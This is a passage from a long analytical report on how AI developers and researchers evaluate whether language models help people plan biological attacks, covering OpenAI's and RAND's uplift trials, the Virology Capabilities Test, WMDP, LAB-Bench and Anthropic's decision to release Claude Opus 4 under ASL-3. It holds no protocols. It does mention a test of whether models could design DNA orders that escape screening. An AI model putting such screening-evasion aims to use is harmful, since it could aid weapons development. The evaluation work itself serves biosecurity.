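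OpenAI also questioned whether statistical significance was the right standard. Scientists adopted strict tests mainly to avoid announcing effects that don't exist. In most fields, missing a real effect does little harm, because somebody can look for it again later. But OpenAI wanted its trial to warn it when a model became dangerous. For that purpose, it said, false negatives could be much more harmful than false positives. A company that misses a danger could release a model that helps someone carry out an attack, whereas a false alarm may lead to further tests and a delayed release.

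The choice of statistical test makes a large difference in a trial the size of OpenAI's. The table shows the author's arithmetic for two groups of 25, assuming a one-sided test and a true effect of half a standard deviation.

| Chance of a false alarm if the model gives no help | Smallest effect detected 80 per cent of the time | Chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
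| 20 per cent | 0.48 standard deviations | 82 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 0.70 standard deviations | 55 per cent |
| 0.2 per cent (5 per cent corrected for 25 tests) | 1.05 standard deviations | 13 per cent |

With the correction, OpenAI would miss an effect of this size about seven times out of eight. If it accepted a one-in-five chance of a false alarm, it would miss the effect less than one time in five. More participants would also help, but OpenAI would need about 50 in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this effect at the 5 per cent level, and about 110 with the correction. OpenAI said it kept the trial small because every extra participant costs money and becomes one more person who has studied how to make a biological threat.

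A more lenient test would not settle how much uplift is too much. To show that a model is safe enough, a developer would have to name the smallest worrying effect and then show that the data exclude it. OpenAI said that nobody yet knew what level of increased access to information would be dangerous, and its threshold of 8 out of 10 was provisional. Without agreement on how large a gain is worrying, a statistically significant gain of 0.3 points might be harmless and a non-significant gain of 0.88 points might matter a great deal.

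OpenAI doubted that a lack of information held most attackers back. Participants in its trial found detailed protocols online more easily than it had expected, even for quite dangerous agents, yet bioterrorism is rare. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 attacks with biological weapons among nearly 210,000 terrorist attacks over about 50 years. OpenAI inferred that the bottleneck was more likely to be access to a wet lab or expertise in fields such as microbiology and virology.

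If so, even a clear improvement on OpenAI's written tasks might have added little to the danger. But the same argument makes the trials less reassuring, because a model might help with the expertise attackers lack and still show no gain on tasks people can do with a search engine. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, pointed out that text-based trials, including Meta's and the one Anthropic later ran for Claude Opus 4, do not capture the physical skills people learn at the bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reported a trial in which novices worked in a laboratory.

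"No significant uplift" meant only that the chatbots of 2023 did not greatly improve people's ability to write plans or answer questions about biological attacks, at least under the conditions RAND and OpenAI set. Meta's result suggests the same about Llama 3, though nobody outside the company can judge how strong that evidence is. The trials did not show that uplift was zero, and neither RAND nor OpenAI had measured what a novice could do with a model that never refused. A result for GPT-4 also could not be assumed to hold for its successors. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that later models substantially improved novices' performance on computer-based tasks, often to expert level or beyond.

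### How the press and commentators read the trials

Much of the coverage made an uncertain result sound reassuring. OpenAI had written that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. Bloomberg kept "at most" in its opening line, but its headline, *OpenAI says GPT-4 poses little risk of helping create bioweapons*, was more definite. Quartz went further and reported that GPT-4 "doesn't pose a risk" of helping people create biological threats, though it added that this didn't mean everyone was safe.

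Even "at most" was too strong, because 0.88 points was OpenAI's best estimate of the effect for experts, not an upper limit. The true effect could have been larger or smaller. The trial could reliably detect only very large effects, so it could not establish that the effect was mild.

Other outlets were more sceptical. Semafor called the result "good news, sort of". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Probably Won’t Make a Bioweapon* mocked the idea that the public should feel relieved because GPT-4 made bioterrorism only a little easier. It also implied that all the participants had used the research-only model, which would make the small gain among students look more reassuring than it was. The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons* called the results "preliminary at best" because the model had no tools. Some coverage did mention the footnote on total accuracy;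 the short post *OpenAI says there’s only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons* quoted it.

RAND's own wording of its result changed in a similar way. In a summary, RAND wrote that the models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack, which leaves room for a change too small to measure. According to Walsh, the report and its press release together concluded that language models "do not increase the risk" of an attack by a non-state actor. He thought this might overstate the findings, since the exercise had tested only planning. But DailyAI quoted Mouton as saying that although existing models had failed to close the knowledge gap, later ones would not necessarily fail too.

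Walsh also pointed out that a company testing its own model has an interest in the result. Independent researchers don't have that conflict, but they may not get access to unreleased models or to versions that don't refuse requests. The trials of January 2024 fit this pattern, since OpenAI could give its experts a model that answered everything, while RAND's teams faced the safeguards on the chatbots they used.

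Some researchers took the trials as evidence that public concern went further than the science supported. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, December 2024) reviewed the published studies and concluded that current language models did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with the internet. It cited a US national commission on biotechnology that had reached a similar conclusion in January 2024. It also criticised the studies for small samples, limited reporting and the involvement of Gryphon Scientific in most of them. Two of RAND's eight judges came from Gryphon, which also wrote and graded OpenAI's tasks, so the two trials were less independent of each other than they appear.

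Peppin and colleagues wrote in the caption to their table of studies that every comparison with the internet had found a non-significant increase in risk. But RAND's teams had scored slightly lower with a chatbot, and the table lists the significance of Anthropic's result for Claude 3, a "minor uplift", as unclear. They argued more convincingly that anyone who wants to base policy on uplift should first show how better access to information would lead to a completed attack, through all the later stages that require materials, equipment and skill.

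*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), published by RAND, took the opposite view of newer models. It warned that safety assessments had relied too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier and might create a false sense of security. It cited the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. A single case from chemistry is weak evidence about biology, but it does bear on an assumption that none of the three trials had tested: that a lack of practical skill will stop a determined person who has good written instructions.

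## The Virology Capabilities Test and other written biology tests

Developers rely heavily on written tests because they are much cheaper than controlled trials. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's tests for biological risk, half of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

They identified three public tests as the most common. The hardest was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published in April 2025. It was meant to measure some of the tacit knowledge that earlier written tests had missed.

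### How SecureBio built the test

Each VCT question describes a problem in a virology experiment, and the person or model taking the test must work out what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* likens this to asking a colleague for advice, which often means showing them a picture of your cells. According to SecureBio, 68 virologists submitted more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Its recruits averaged almost six years of research experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who wrote it.

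To find questions that people could not answer by looking things up, SecureBio gave the questions to non-experts with web search and discarded those they could answer. The remaining 322 depend on knowledge that virologists tend to pick up in lab meetings and hallway conversations, and 221 of them include an image. Images probably make searching even harder, since a beginner may not know how to describe what matters in the picture.

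The VCT's questions cover methods that could be misused and closely related ones. SecureBio left out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous. Researchers use all the included methods every day for beneficial work, and SecureBio stressed that the VCT does not measure hazardousness as such.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes the most difficult version of the test, in which each question comes with several statements. To get a question right, a model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

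This rule produces low scores even for people who know a lot, and a fairly modest difference in knowledge can nearly double the score. As an invented example, suppose that every question has five statements and that errors are independent. Someone who judges 75 per cent of the statements correctly would get only 24 per cent of the questions right, while someone who judges 85 per cent correctly would get 44 per cent. Guessing would get about 3 per cent right.

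### Models against virologists

For a human comparison, SecureBio gave virologists questions in the areas where they said they were most expert. They had access to the internet, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a short post announcing the test. The virologists averaged 22.1 per cent.

OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent on the whole test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6 per cent, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33.6 per cent. SecureBio also made a fairer comparison, scoring each model against each virologist on only the questions that virologist had answered. On this measure, o3 beat 94 per cent of the virologists, Gemini 2.5 Pro 81 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 75 per cent. All but one of the leading models did better than the experts, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*.

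SecureBio's explanation was that each answer represents the consensus of a few virologists. Individual experts were worse than expected at identifying that consensus, and models were surprisingly good at it. Models are trained on scattered advice from across the field, whereas a virologist has worked closely with only some of its methods.

The first model to beat the median virologist on the VCT was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, a month after RAND and OpenAI published their trials. Models had this ability for more than a year before anyone published a test that could detect it, so part of the alarm in 2025 came from a new measurement rather than a sudden advance. The post announcing the VCT cited the delay as a reason for more rigorous testing before release.

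The VCT does not measure uplift, however, because SecureBio compared models working alone with experts who had the internet.

### WMDP and LAB-Bench

The other two common tests are older and easier. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, the writers asked about precursors to hazardous knowledge or closely related topics.

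Li and colleagues also wanted to help researchers develop ways to remove hazardous knowledge from models. This may be why, as Ho and Berg observed, many of the questions resemble a science quiz more than a real task. Li and colleagues acknowledged that, for some of the biology covered, a low-skilled person could readily find most of the knowledge online.

LAB-Bench, published the same year by the research organisation FutureHouse, measures whether a model would make a useful research assistant. Its multiple-choice questions cover skills such as interpreting figures, manipulating DNA sequences and finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. FutureHouse did not design it to measure dangerous abilities. In the protocol section, ProtocolQA, models must find errors that FutureHouse inserted into published protocols. Ho and Berg pointed out that a real attacker could use the correct published version.

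Models' scores rose to expert level on both tests within about a year. The table gives figures from *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Laura Hiscott, with SecureBio's figures for the VCT.

| Test | Published | Experts' average | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | March 2024 | 60 per cent | about 87 per cent (o1, December 2024) |
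| ProtocolQA, from LAB-Bench | 2024 | 79 per cent | 78 per cent (o3, April 2025) |
| VCT | April 2025 | 22.1 per cent | 43.8 per cent (o3, April 2025) |

Anthropic used four sections of LAB-Bench and set the threshold at human level on all four. Claude Opus 4 reached or exceeded that level on three but fell well short on interpreting figures. The model therefore did not pass LAB-Bench by Anthropic's rule, although Ho and Berg described the test as largely saturated.

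### What passing a test shows

Whether the VCT is saturated depends on the definition. Ho and Berg did not count it among the saturated tests because even the best model was getting more than half the questions wrong. Anthropic considered it saturated because its models had already passed the experts' average, its chosen threshold. A test on which models can still improve substantially can track progress from one model to the next, even after it has stopped working as a rule-out test.

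A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous either. Li and colleagues noted that a model may do well on WMDP and still be unable to combine its knowledge into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon.

How much a pass should change a developer's mind depends on how many harmless models would also pass. In an invented example, a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous, and assumes that any dangerous model would pass the test. If the model fails, the chance falls to zero. A pass raises it to 36 per cent if one in five harmless models would also pass, but only to 11 per cent if nine in ten would.

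As models improve in general, more harmless ones are likely to pass, so a pass becomes less informative. Ho and Berg thought beating experts on the VCT was stronger evidence than beating them on the older tests, because the VCT was so difficult and focused on tacit knowledge. They still considered a high score highly ambiguous.

Anthropic, for example, released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2, its baseline protections, in February 2025, although the model did better on the VCT than the average expert. (The website TakeOverBench, which collects such results, lists the model's score as 31 per cent in *Biological weapons development*.) In May, Anthropic also released Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, although it too had beaten the experts. Anthropic had other evidence about both models, including expert red teaming and its own long-form virology tasks, and judged that they remained below the CBRN-3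 threshold.

The VCT results therefore cannot explain why Anthropic applied ASL-3 only to Opus 4. Opus 4 scored slightly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4 scored slightly lower, but all three scored above the experts' average. The results mattered because a low VCT score would have been a simple way to satisfy Anthropic's 2024 rule. Without one, Anthropic had to rely more on small trials and expert opinion, which are harder to interpret.

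A sceptic might say that Anthropic declared the test uninformative only after its models had crossed the threshold it set. Hendrycks and Hiscott made a similar complaint in AI Frontiers, writing that companies were setting their thresholds so high that real virologists, whose skills are sufficient to cause serious harm, might count as "not concerning enough". They have a point about thresholds that rise whenever a model passes them. But virologists can cause serious harm partly because they can handle a virus, notice when something looks wrong and get into a laboratory, and the VCT measures none of those abilities.

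### Whether a novice could use the answers

Ho and Berg were generally sceptical of inferring uplift from multiple-choice tests, because choosing correct statements from a list is very different from teaching someone to do laboratory work. People who doubt the biological risk of language models often point to physical skills and access to well-equipped laboratories. Neither written questions nor the earlier trials can properly test these factors.

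Hendrycks and Hiscott replied that the VCT was aimed at this gap between theory and practice. They accepted that a high WMDP score left room for doubt, because WMDP mostly tests theory. The VCT questions came from practical problems that virologists had encountered in the lab. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cited BioLP-bench, another test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, on which OpenAI's o4-mini scored 34 per cent and experts scored 38 per cent.

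This is a good answer to the claim that models know only what is in textbooks. Ho and Berg partly agreed, because not all tacit knowledge is physical and much of it can be put into words. They added that expert virologists do not seem to consider hands-on skill much more important than other obstacles.

It is less clear that a novice would benefit. SecureBio conceded that, to some degree, asking such detailed questions takes considerable expertise. But it argued that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can take a beginner far enough to get stuck, and that the VCT covers the problems on which people are then most likely to fail without experienced help. However, a virologist wrote each VCT question and chose which details to include. A novice would have to notice those details, describe them accurately and then carry out the advice.

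Hendrycks and Hiscott went much further, claiming that publicly available models increase biological risk "by orders of magnitude". They reasoned that only a few hundred people from top virology programmes have these skills now, while hundreds of millions use language models. The argument assumes that everyone with access to a model effectively gains a virologist's skills. The VCT tested only the models, so it cannot support that assumption.

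SecureBio asked some of the virologists who took part whether a model that could match them on such problems would make them more productive. Almost all expected large productivity gains, but none were using a language model in their work at the time.

SecureBio said in 2025 that it and others would soon study whether models improve the results of real experiments. Anthropic had also funded longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skills, and admitted it was unsure how uplift on a test translates into real-world uplift.

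### Scores in 2026

Models have continued to improve on the VCT, though less than on some other benchmarks. In April 2026, SecureBio tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0 per cent and outperformed every virologist who had taken the test. Only one earlier model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had done so. In June, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reported a score of about 54 per cent for OpenAI's next flagship model, roughly 10 points more than o3 had scored 14 months earlier.

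Some of the answers still marked wrong may be correct. When SecureBio first published the test, it had already found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers. It suggested that expert knowledge might stop being a reliable standard in such cases.

SecureBio has since built more tests, but models have passed the human level on those too. One of them, World Class Bio, has 96 open-ended questions about knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68 per cent on it. SecureBio reported that on all four of its knowledge tests, the model did better than any human expert.

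*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a harder successor to LAB-Bench, largely replaced multiple-choice questions with open ones and often required models to find the relevant paper or read a file themselves. Accuracy on comparable groups of tasks fell by 26 to 46 points, depending on the model and the task. Expert-level scores on the first version thus did not carry over to more realistic work. Because the content changed as well as the format, the drop does not show how much multiple choice had inflated scores.

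Safeguards have made some scores harder to compare. On SecureBio's test about especially dangerous human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 per cent of the questions but scored higher than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. The questions it answered may have been easier than the rest.

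## Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Its models had already passed most of the multiple-choice tests that might have shown Opus 4 to be low-risk, so the company relied mainly on a small trial in which people planned an attack on paper, two long virology exercises and expert opinion. Opus 4's result in the planning trial was within the range Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company applied ASL-3 anyway. Its statements about earlier models partly explain why.

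### From Claude 3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet

When Anthropic released the Claude 3 models in March 2024, it wrote that its results showed "no indicators of catastrophic risk" and placed all of them at ASL-2. The *Claude 3 Model Card* says the company found it difficult to define a strict threshold for biology, so it set low thresholds as early warnings. One was a rise of more than 25 per cent in accuracy when people below expert level answered advanced questions relevant to bioweapons with the model instead of with Google alone. The other was a 25 per cent improvement over Claude 2.1 on either of two sets of biology questions. If a model had crossed either threshold, Anthropic would have consulted experts and read transcripts closely, but would not automatically have moved the model to ASL-3.

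Claude 3 crossed neither threshold. People using a version without safeguards were faster and slightly more accurate than people with only internet search, but those using the version with safeguards had neither advantage. The model card gives no figures for these differences. The largest Claude 3 model did worse than Claude 2.1 on some questions about biological design, so Anthropic suspected that it had not elicited the model's full capabilities. It acknowledged that its results "do not comprehensively rule out risk". In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that it did not "find indicators of catastrophic risk" in the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's new ability to operate a computer.

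Anthropic changed its language in February 2025. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes the new model as "sufficiently far away from the ASL-3 capability thresholds" for ASL-2 safeguards to remain appropriate. The earlier phrase, "no indicators", had meant that nobody had found a warning sign. The new phrase describes the model's distance from the thresholds, which matches the October 2024 rule requiring Anthropic to show that a model was well below the threshold.

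Anthropic added that there was "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards". It therefore cannot have meant a very large margin when it considered the current model "far" enough from the threshold.

Anthropic found Claude 3.7 Sonnet harder to judge than earlier models. Its Frontier Red Team tests each model and reports on what it can do, and a separate Alignment Stress Testing team critiques the report. The first results for 3.7 Sonnet were complicated enough that the two teams exchanged several rounds of comments. Anthropic kept the model at ASL-2 but sped up its work on filters and monitoring.

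### A decision made in advance

After that release, Anthropic decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. It wanted to have the protections ready before they were required, and to start early on fixing the faults it expected to find in them.

Anthropic might have released Opus 4 under ASL-3 even if the model had done somewhat worse on the tests, so the decision is weaker evidence about the model than it first appears. The results still mattered because they could have shown that even ASL-3 was not enough, and they determined what Anthropic could say about whether the protections were necessary.

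Anthropic said it had "not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 has definitively passed the capabilities threshold". It wrote that it "cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks" and called the ASL-3 measures "precautionary" and "provisional". It revised the system card twice over the next four months without changing these sentences. Anthropic also said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

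Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision, using a report that compiled the scores of every version of the model tested during training. Anthropic considered it cautious to include every version, because some had done better on weapons-related tests and others in different areas.

### The planning trial

The most direct evidence on uplift came from a trial in which people tried to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon, without doing any laboratory work. Anthropic used groups of 8 to 10 people, hired through SepalAI and Mercor, and gave them up to two days. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other participants also had Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 with the safeguards removed and with extended reasoning and research tools available. The consultancy Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key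 steps.

The control group averaged 25% ± 13%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11% and the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%. Anthropic reported these results as uplifts of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. All the participants, including those with Opus 4, made critical failures. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025) added that participants with the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical failures than the control group.

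Anthropic presented the trial as an important update to a similarly designed 2023 experiment, evidently RAND's, which had found no significant difference. It noted that models had improved substantially since then. But RAND's teams had used public chatbots that refused many of their questions, while Anthropic's participants used models without safeguards. Some of the difference between the two results may come from removing those refusals.

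Anthropic interpreted the ratios using two thresholds from its own threat analysis. An uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. When Anthropic introduced these numbers in February, they referred to uplift in a "real-world" trial. It applied similar thresholds to written plans to be conservative, because a written trial leaves out obstacles such as tacit knowledge, access to materials and the persistence an attacker would need. Neither system card explains how Anthropic arrived at 2.8 or 5.

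The upper threshold, a score five times the control group's, could not be reached in this trial. The control group scored 25 per cent, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high (author's arithmetic). Anthropic had an alternative upper threshold, which it called a "raw uplift" of 0.8. In February it had described this more clearly as an average score of 80 per cent among people using the model, a threshold it had registered before the trial.

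With a control score of 25 per cent, the 2.8-times line falls at 70 per cent and the alternative upper line at 80 per cent (author's arithmetic). Only ten points on Deloitte's rubric separated an acceptable result from one that indicated ASL-3 capabilities. The Opus 4 group scored seven points below the lower line.

The ratio of two groups' scores can also differ greatly from the ratio of their successful attacks. In a hypothetical attack with five independent steps that must all go right, one group gets each step right 25 per cent of the time and another group 63 per cent. The second group's average score is about 2.5 times the first group's, but it completes all five steps about 100 times as often, in 9.9 per cent of attempts instead of 0.1 per cent. If the attack also requires a sixth step that both groups always get wrong, neither ever succeeds, despite the difference in their scores.

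Anthropic's trial cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because every participant had critical failures. The company used a probabilistic model to estimate real-world risk from the test results, but gave no details of the model in the system card.

### How uncertain the ratio is

Anthropic does not define the ± figures in the system card. They could be standard deviations of individual scores, or they could be standard errors or confidence intervals, which describe how precisely the trial measured each average. The calculations that follow are this report's own.

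The simplest way to bound the ratio is to take the ends of the stated ranges. If the true averages were 50 per cent with Opus 4 and 38 per cent without it, the ratio would be about 1.3, a modest gain. If they were 76 and 12 per cent, it would be about 6.3, above both of Anthropic's thresholds. Both extremes are unlikely, because each requires the two groups' averages to be wrong in opposite directions.

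A more realistic range takes this into account. If *m* is a group's average and *s* the standard error of that average, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is approximately

√((*s*₁/*m*₁)² + (*s*₀/*m*₀)²)

where 1 stands for the group with the model and 0 for the control group. Most of the uncertainty comes from the control group. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, each average has a standard error of about 4.3 points. That is 7 per cent of the Opus 4 group's score but 17 per cent of the control group's.

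The table shows the results for two possible meanings of the ± figures, again with nine people in each group. The last two columns give results calculated with no prior view about the size of the uplift.

| Meaning of ± | 95 per cent range for Opus 4's ratio | Chance that Opus 4's true ratio is above 2.8 | Chance that Sonnet 4's true ratio is above 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of individual scores | 1.8 to 3.6 | 29 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
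| 95 per cent confidence interval for the average | 1.4 to 4.4 | 36 per cent | 5 per cent |

If the figures are instead standard errors, the trial barely limits how high the ratio could be. On both readings in the table, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that Opus 4's uplift exceeded the acceptable range. Sonnet 4's uplift was probably within it.

It is much less doubtful that Opus 4 provided some uplift. The gap between the Opus 4 group and the control group is about 2.9 standard deviations on the first reading and 1.9 on the second. The formula applied earlier to OpenAI's GPT-4 trial implies that a trial with two groups of nine can reliably detect a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations. Anthropic published no significance test, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The 2024 trials had found no comparable gap.

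### The change of rubric

The trials of 3.7 Sonnet add another source of uncertainty, because a plan could evidently score very high on the rubric and still not work. Anthropic reported two trials of that model in February, in which participants had 12 hours over two days. People hired through Sepal averaged 24% ± 9% without a model and 50% ± 21% with one. Anthropic's own employees averaged 27% ± 9% and 57% ± 20%. The ratio was about 2.1 in both trials. One employee scored 91%, but nobody in either trial produced a convincing plan without critical failures.

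The Opus 4 system card reports an uplift of 1.53 times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more than a quarter lower than the earlier figure for the same model. Anthropic attributed the drop to an updated scoring rubric from Deloitte.

Anthropic kept the thresholds at 2.8 and 5 and did not explain why they still suited the new scale. If the old rubric would have raised Opus 4's ratio in the same proportion as 3.7 Sonnet's, the ratio would have been about 3.5 instead of 2.53 (author's arithmetic), clearly outside the acceptable range. The effect may not have been proportional, since high scores have less room to rise, but a scoring change of this size matters more than the small gap between 2.53 and 2.8.

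The new rubric allows a fairer comparison between models, with uplift ratios of 1.53 for 3.7 Sonnet, 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. February's figure of 2.1 for 3.7 Sonnet used the earlier rubric, so comparing it with Sonnet 4's 1.70 would wrongly suggest that Sonnet 4 gave people less help.

### Deloitte's red teaming

Deloitte staff with extensive experience in biosecurity also spent three days questioning the models, using standard and helpful-only versions. Anthropic asked them whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harmful use, but set no pass mark for the exercise.

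They noted that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process of acquiring a biological weapon. Sonnet 4 had also improved in some parts, but they did not think this was enough to increase harm. Several of Anthropic's outside partners said that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic did not say what the difference was, so readers can't tell how much weight to give the remark.

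Both models continued to make critical errors, but Anthropic slightly changed how it described them. In February it had written that 3.7 Sonnet's errors "would have prevented real-world success". In May it wrote that the new models' errors would have done so "for many actors", which leaves open the possibility that some people could have succeeded despite the errors.

### The virology tasks and the knowledge questions

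In the long-form virology tasks, a model works through the process of acquiring a pathogen without a human participant. Anthropic developed the tasks with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science. Each of the two tasks covers the overall workflow design and the laboratory protocols for a different agent. A score below 0.5 rules out ASL-3 capabilities, a score above 0.8 counts as evidence that the model has them, and a score in between calls for more testing.

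| Test | Anthropic's lines | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology task 1 | ruled out below 0.5, ruled in above 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Virology task 2 | ruled out below 0.5, ruled in above 0.8 | 0.635 | 0.72 |
| Knowledge questions answered as well as or better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

Opus 4 scored 0.83 on the first task, above the rule-in line. Anthropic wrote only that the model's performance on both tasks had increased its concern, and did not explain why 0.83 was not enough to rule the model in. It may have wanted the model to pass both tasks, or it may have considered 0.83 too close to the line to be decisive. But Opus 4 met Anthropic's criterion, read literally, on one of the two tasks, so "cannot rule out" describes the evidence rather mildly.

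The 0.83 may overstate how much the model would help a novice. It is the best result from five attempts, and a novice with five different answers might not know which to trust. Anthropic also attributed most of the improvement over 3.7 Sonnet to the design of molecular sequences, not to the laboratory protocols. A model can therefore score much higher on this test without giving a novice much more help in the laboratory.

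The scores are hard to compare with earlier ones. In February, Anthropic reported 69.7 per cent for 3.7 Sonnet on a single 13-part virology task. That is higher than either of Sonnet 4's scores, yet Anthropic said Sonnet 4 did slightly better than 3.7 Sonnet. The task or the scoring must have changed between the two system cards.

On a test of knowledge about biological weapons, however, Opus 4 scored below Anthropic's threshold for concern. Deloitte staff wrote the 33 questions, and Anthropic compared the models' answers with those of people who had taken the test in summer 2024, ranging from science graduates to specialists with doctorates. Anthropic used the model's answers as a proxy for those of a novice using the model, and set the threshold at matching or beating the experts on 27 questions. Opus 4 beat them on 17, while 3.7 Sonnet and the upgraded 3.5 Sonnet each beat them on 18.

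A drop of one question means little. Anthropic said that human grading made the scores unreliable, and its own figures support this, since it reported 3.7 Sonnet's score as 17 in February and 18 in May. Even an unreliable test can reveal a large change, but this one showed no sign of one. Opus 4 was more useful to people planning an attack, but apparently not because it answered these questions better. The models' improved use of tools and their ability to stay on track during long tasks may have mattered more.

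Written tests from other organisations did little to settle whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections. Its score on the Virology Capabilities Test was too high to rule out ASL-3, and in February Anthropic had stopped treating LAB-Bench as a valid way to do so. No model succeeded in a SecureBio test of whether models could design DNA orders that would both escape screening and produce a working result.

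Deloitte played an unusually large part in producing the evidence. It scored the planning trial, carried out the red teaming, wrote the knowledge questions and helped develop the virology tasks. A mistaken belief at Deloitte about which steps are difficult could have affected all four. The results did not all agree, which suggests that no single bias determined them, but they are less independent than they appear.

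Anthropic also had a little laboratory evidence from a pilot study it ran in 2024, in which eight people followed basic biology protocols, some with a version of Claude and others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but all the participants did surprisingly well, including those without Claude. The study was far too small and its protocols too simple to show whether a model helps. Anthropic took the control group's success as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many people had suggested. If so, good written instructions might be enough for some of the work, so the failure to find uplift is not entirely reassuring.

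### Why a result in the acceptable range led to ASL-3

Anthropic considered Opus 4's result in the planning trial "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". Under the October 2024 rule, Opus 4 could stay at ASL-2 only if it was clearly far below the threshold. A ratio of 2.53 is not far below 2.8, and there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the true ratio is above 2.8. The virology tasks and the red teaming gave Anthropic further reason for doubt.

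*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo's article for TIME, quoted Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that where the company was unsure, "we want to bias towards caution". Kaplan said the company was not claiming to know for sure that the model was risky, but felt that "it's close enough that we can't rule it out". His specific concern was that the model might help a novice terrorist make a much more destructive weapon than would otherwise be possible.

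Kaplan also explained why an uncertain risk could justify the ASL-3 safeguards. Most other terrorist attacks might kill 10 or 100 people, he said, whereas COVID had killed millions. OpenAI had also argued, after its trial of GPT-4, that missing a danger could be worse than raising a false alarm, but it did not have to act on that argument at the time.

Kaplan went further than the system card when he told TIME that a user might attempt to make a virus similar to COVID or an unusually dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". None of the published tests shows this. Every plan in the trial contained critical failures, and nobody had attempted the laboratory work. The statement may rest on the probabilistic model that Anthropic did not describe, or on results it kept private because they were sensitive, so outsiders can't check it.

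Anthropic had commercial reasons to be careful about how it applied ASL-3. Claude was bringing in over $2 billion in annualized revenue, and Kaplan told Perrigo that the company did not want the new measures to affect customers. Perrigo also noted that the policy was voluntary and that Anthropic was the only judge of whether it complied. A company in that position could have pointed to the 2.8 line and kept Opus 4 at ASL-2. Anthropic deserves credit for not doing so, although by then it had already decided to prepare the protections.

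Some critics doubted that the evidence justified even a precaution, and Ho and Berg asked whether the tests supported the decision. Anthropic acknowledged in September that its own staff debated how large the risk was and whether anyone could meaningfully estimate it.

### Why Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, on the same day under its baseline protections because it concluded that the model had not improved enough in the relevant areas to need ASL-3. Sonnet 4's uplift of 1.70 times was only slightly above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 1.53 and well below the 2.8 threshold. Deloitte's experts found it similar to 3.7 Sonnet and clearly weaker than Opus 4.

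The evidence on Sonnet 4 had gaps. Participants in the planning trial used an earlier version of the model that was probably less capable than the released one, and Anthropic called the results initial. It planned more analysis but did not expect this to change its decision. Sonnet 4 also scored above the 0.5 threshold on both virology tasks, so by Anthropic's own criterion those tests could not rule out ASL-3 capabilities.

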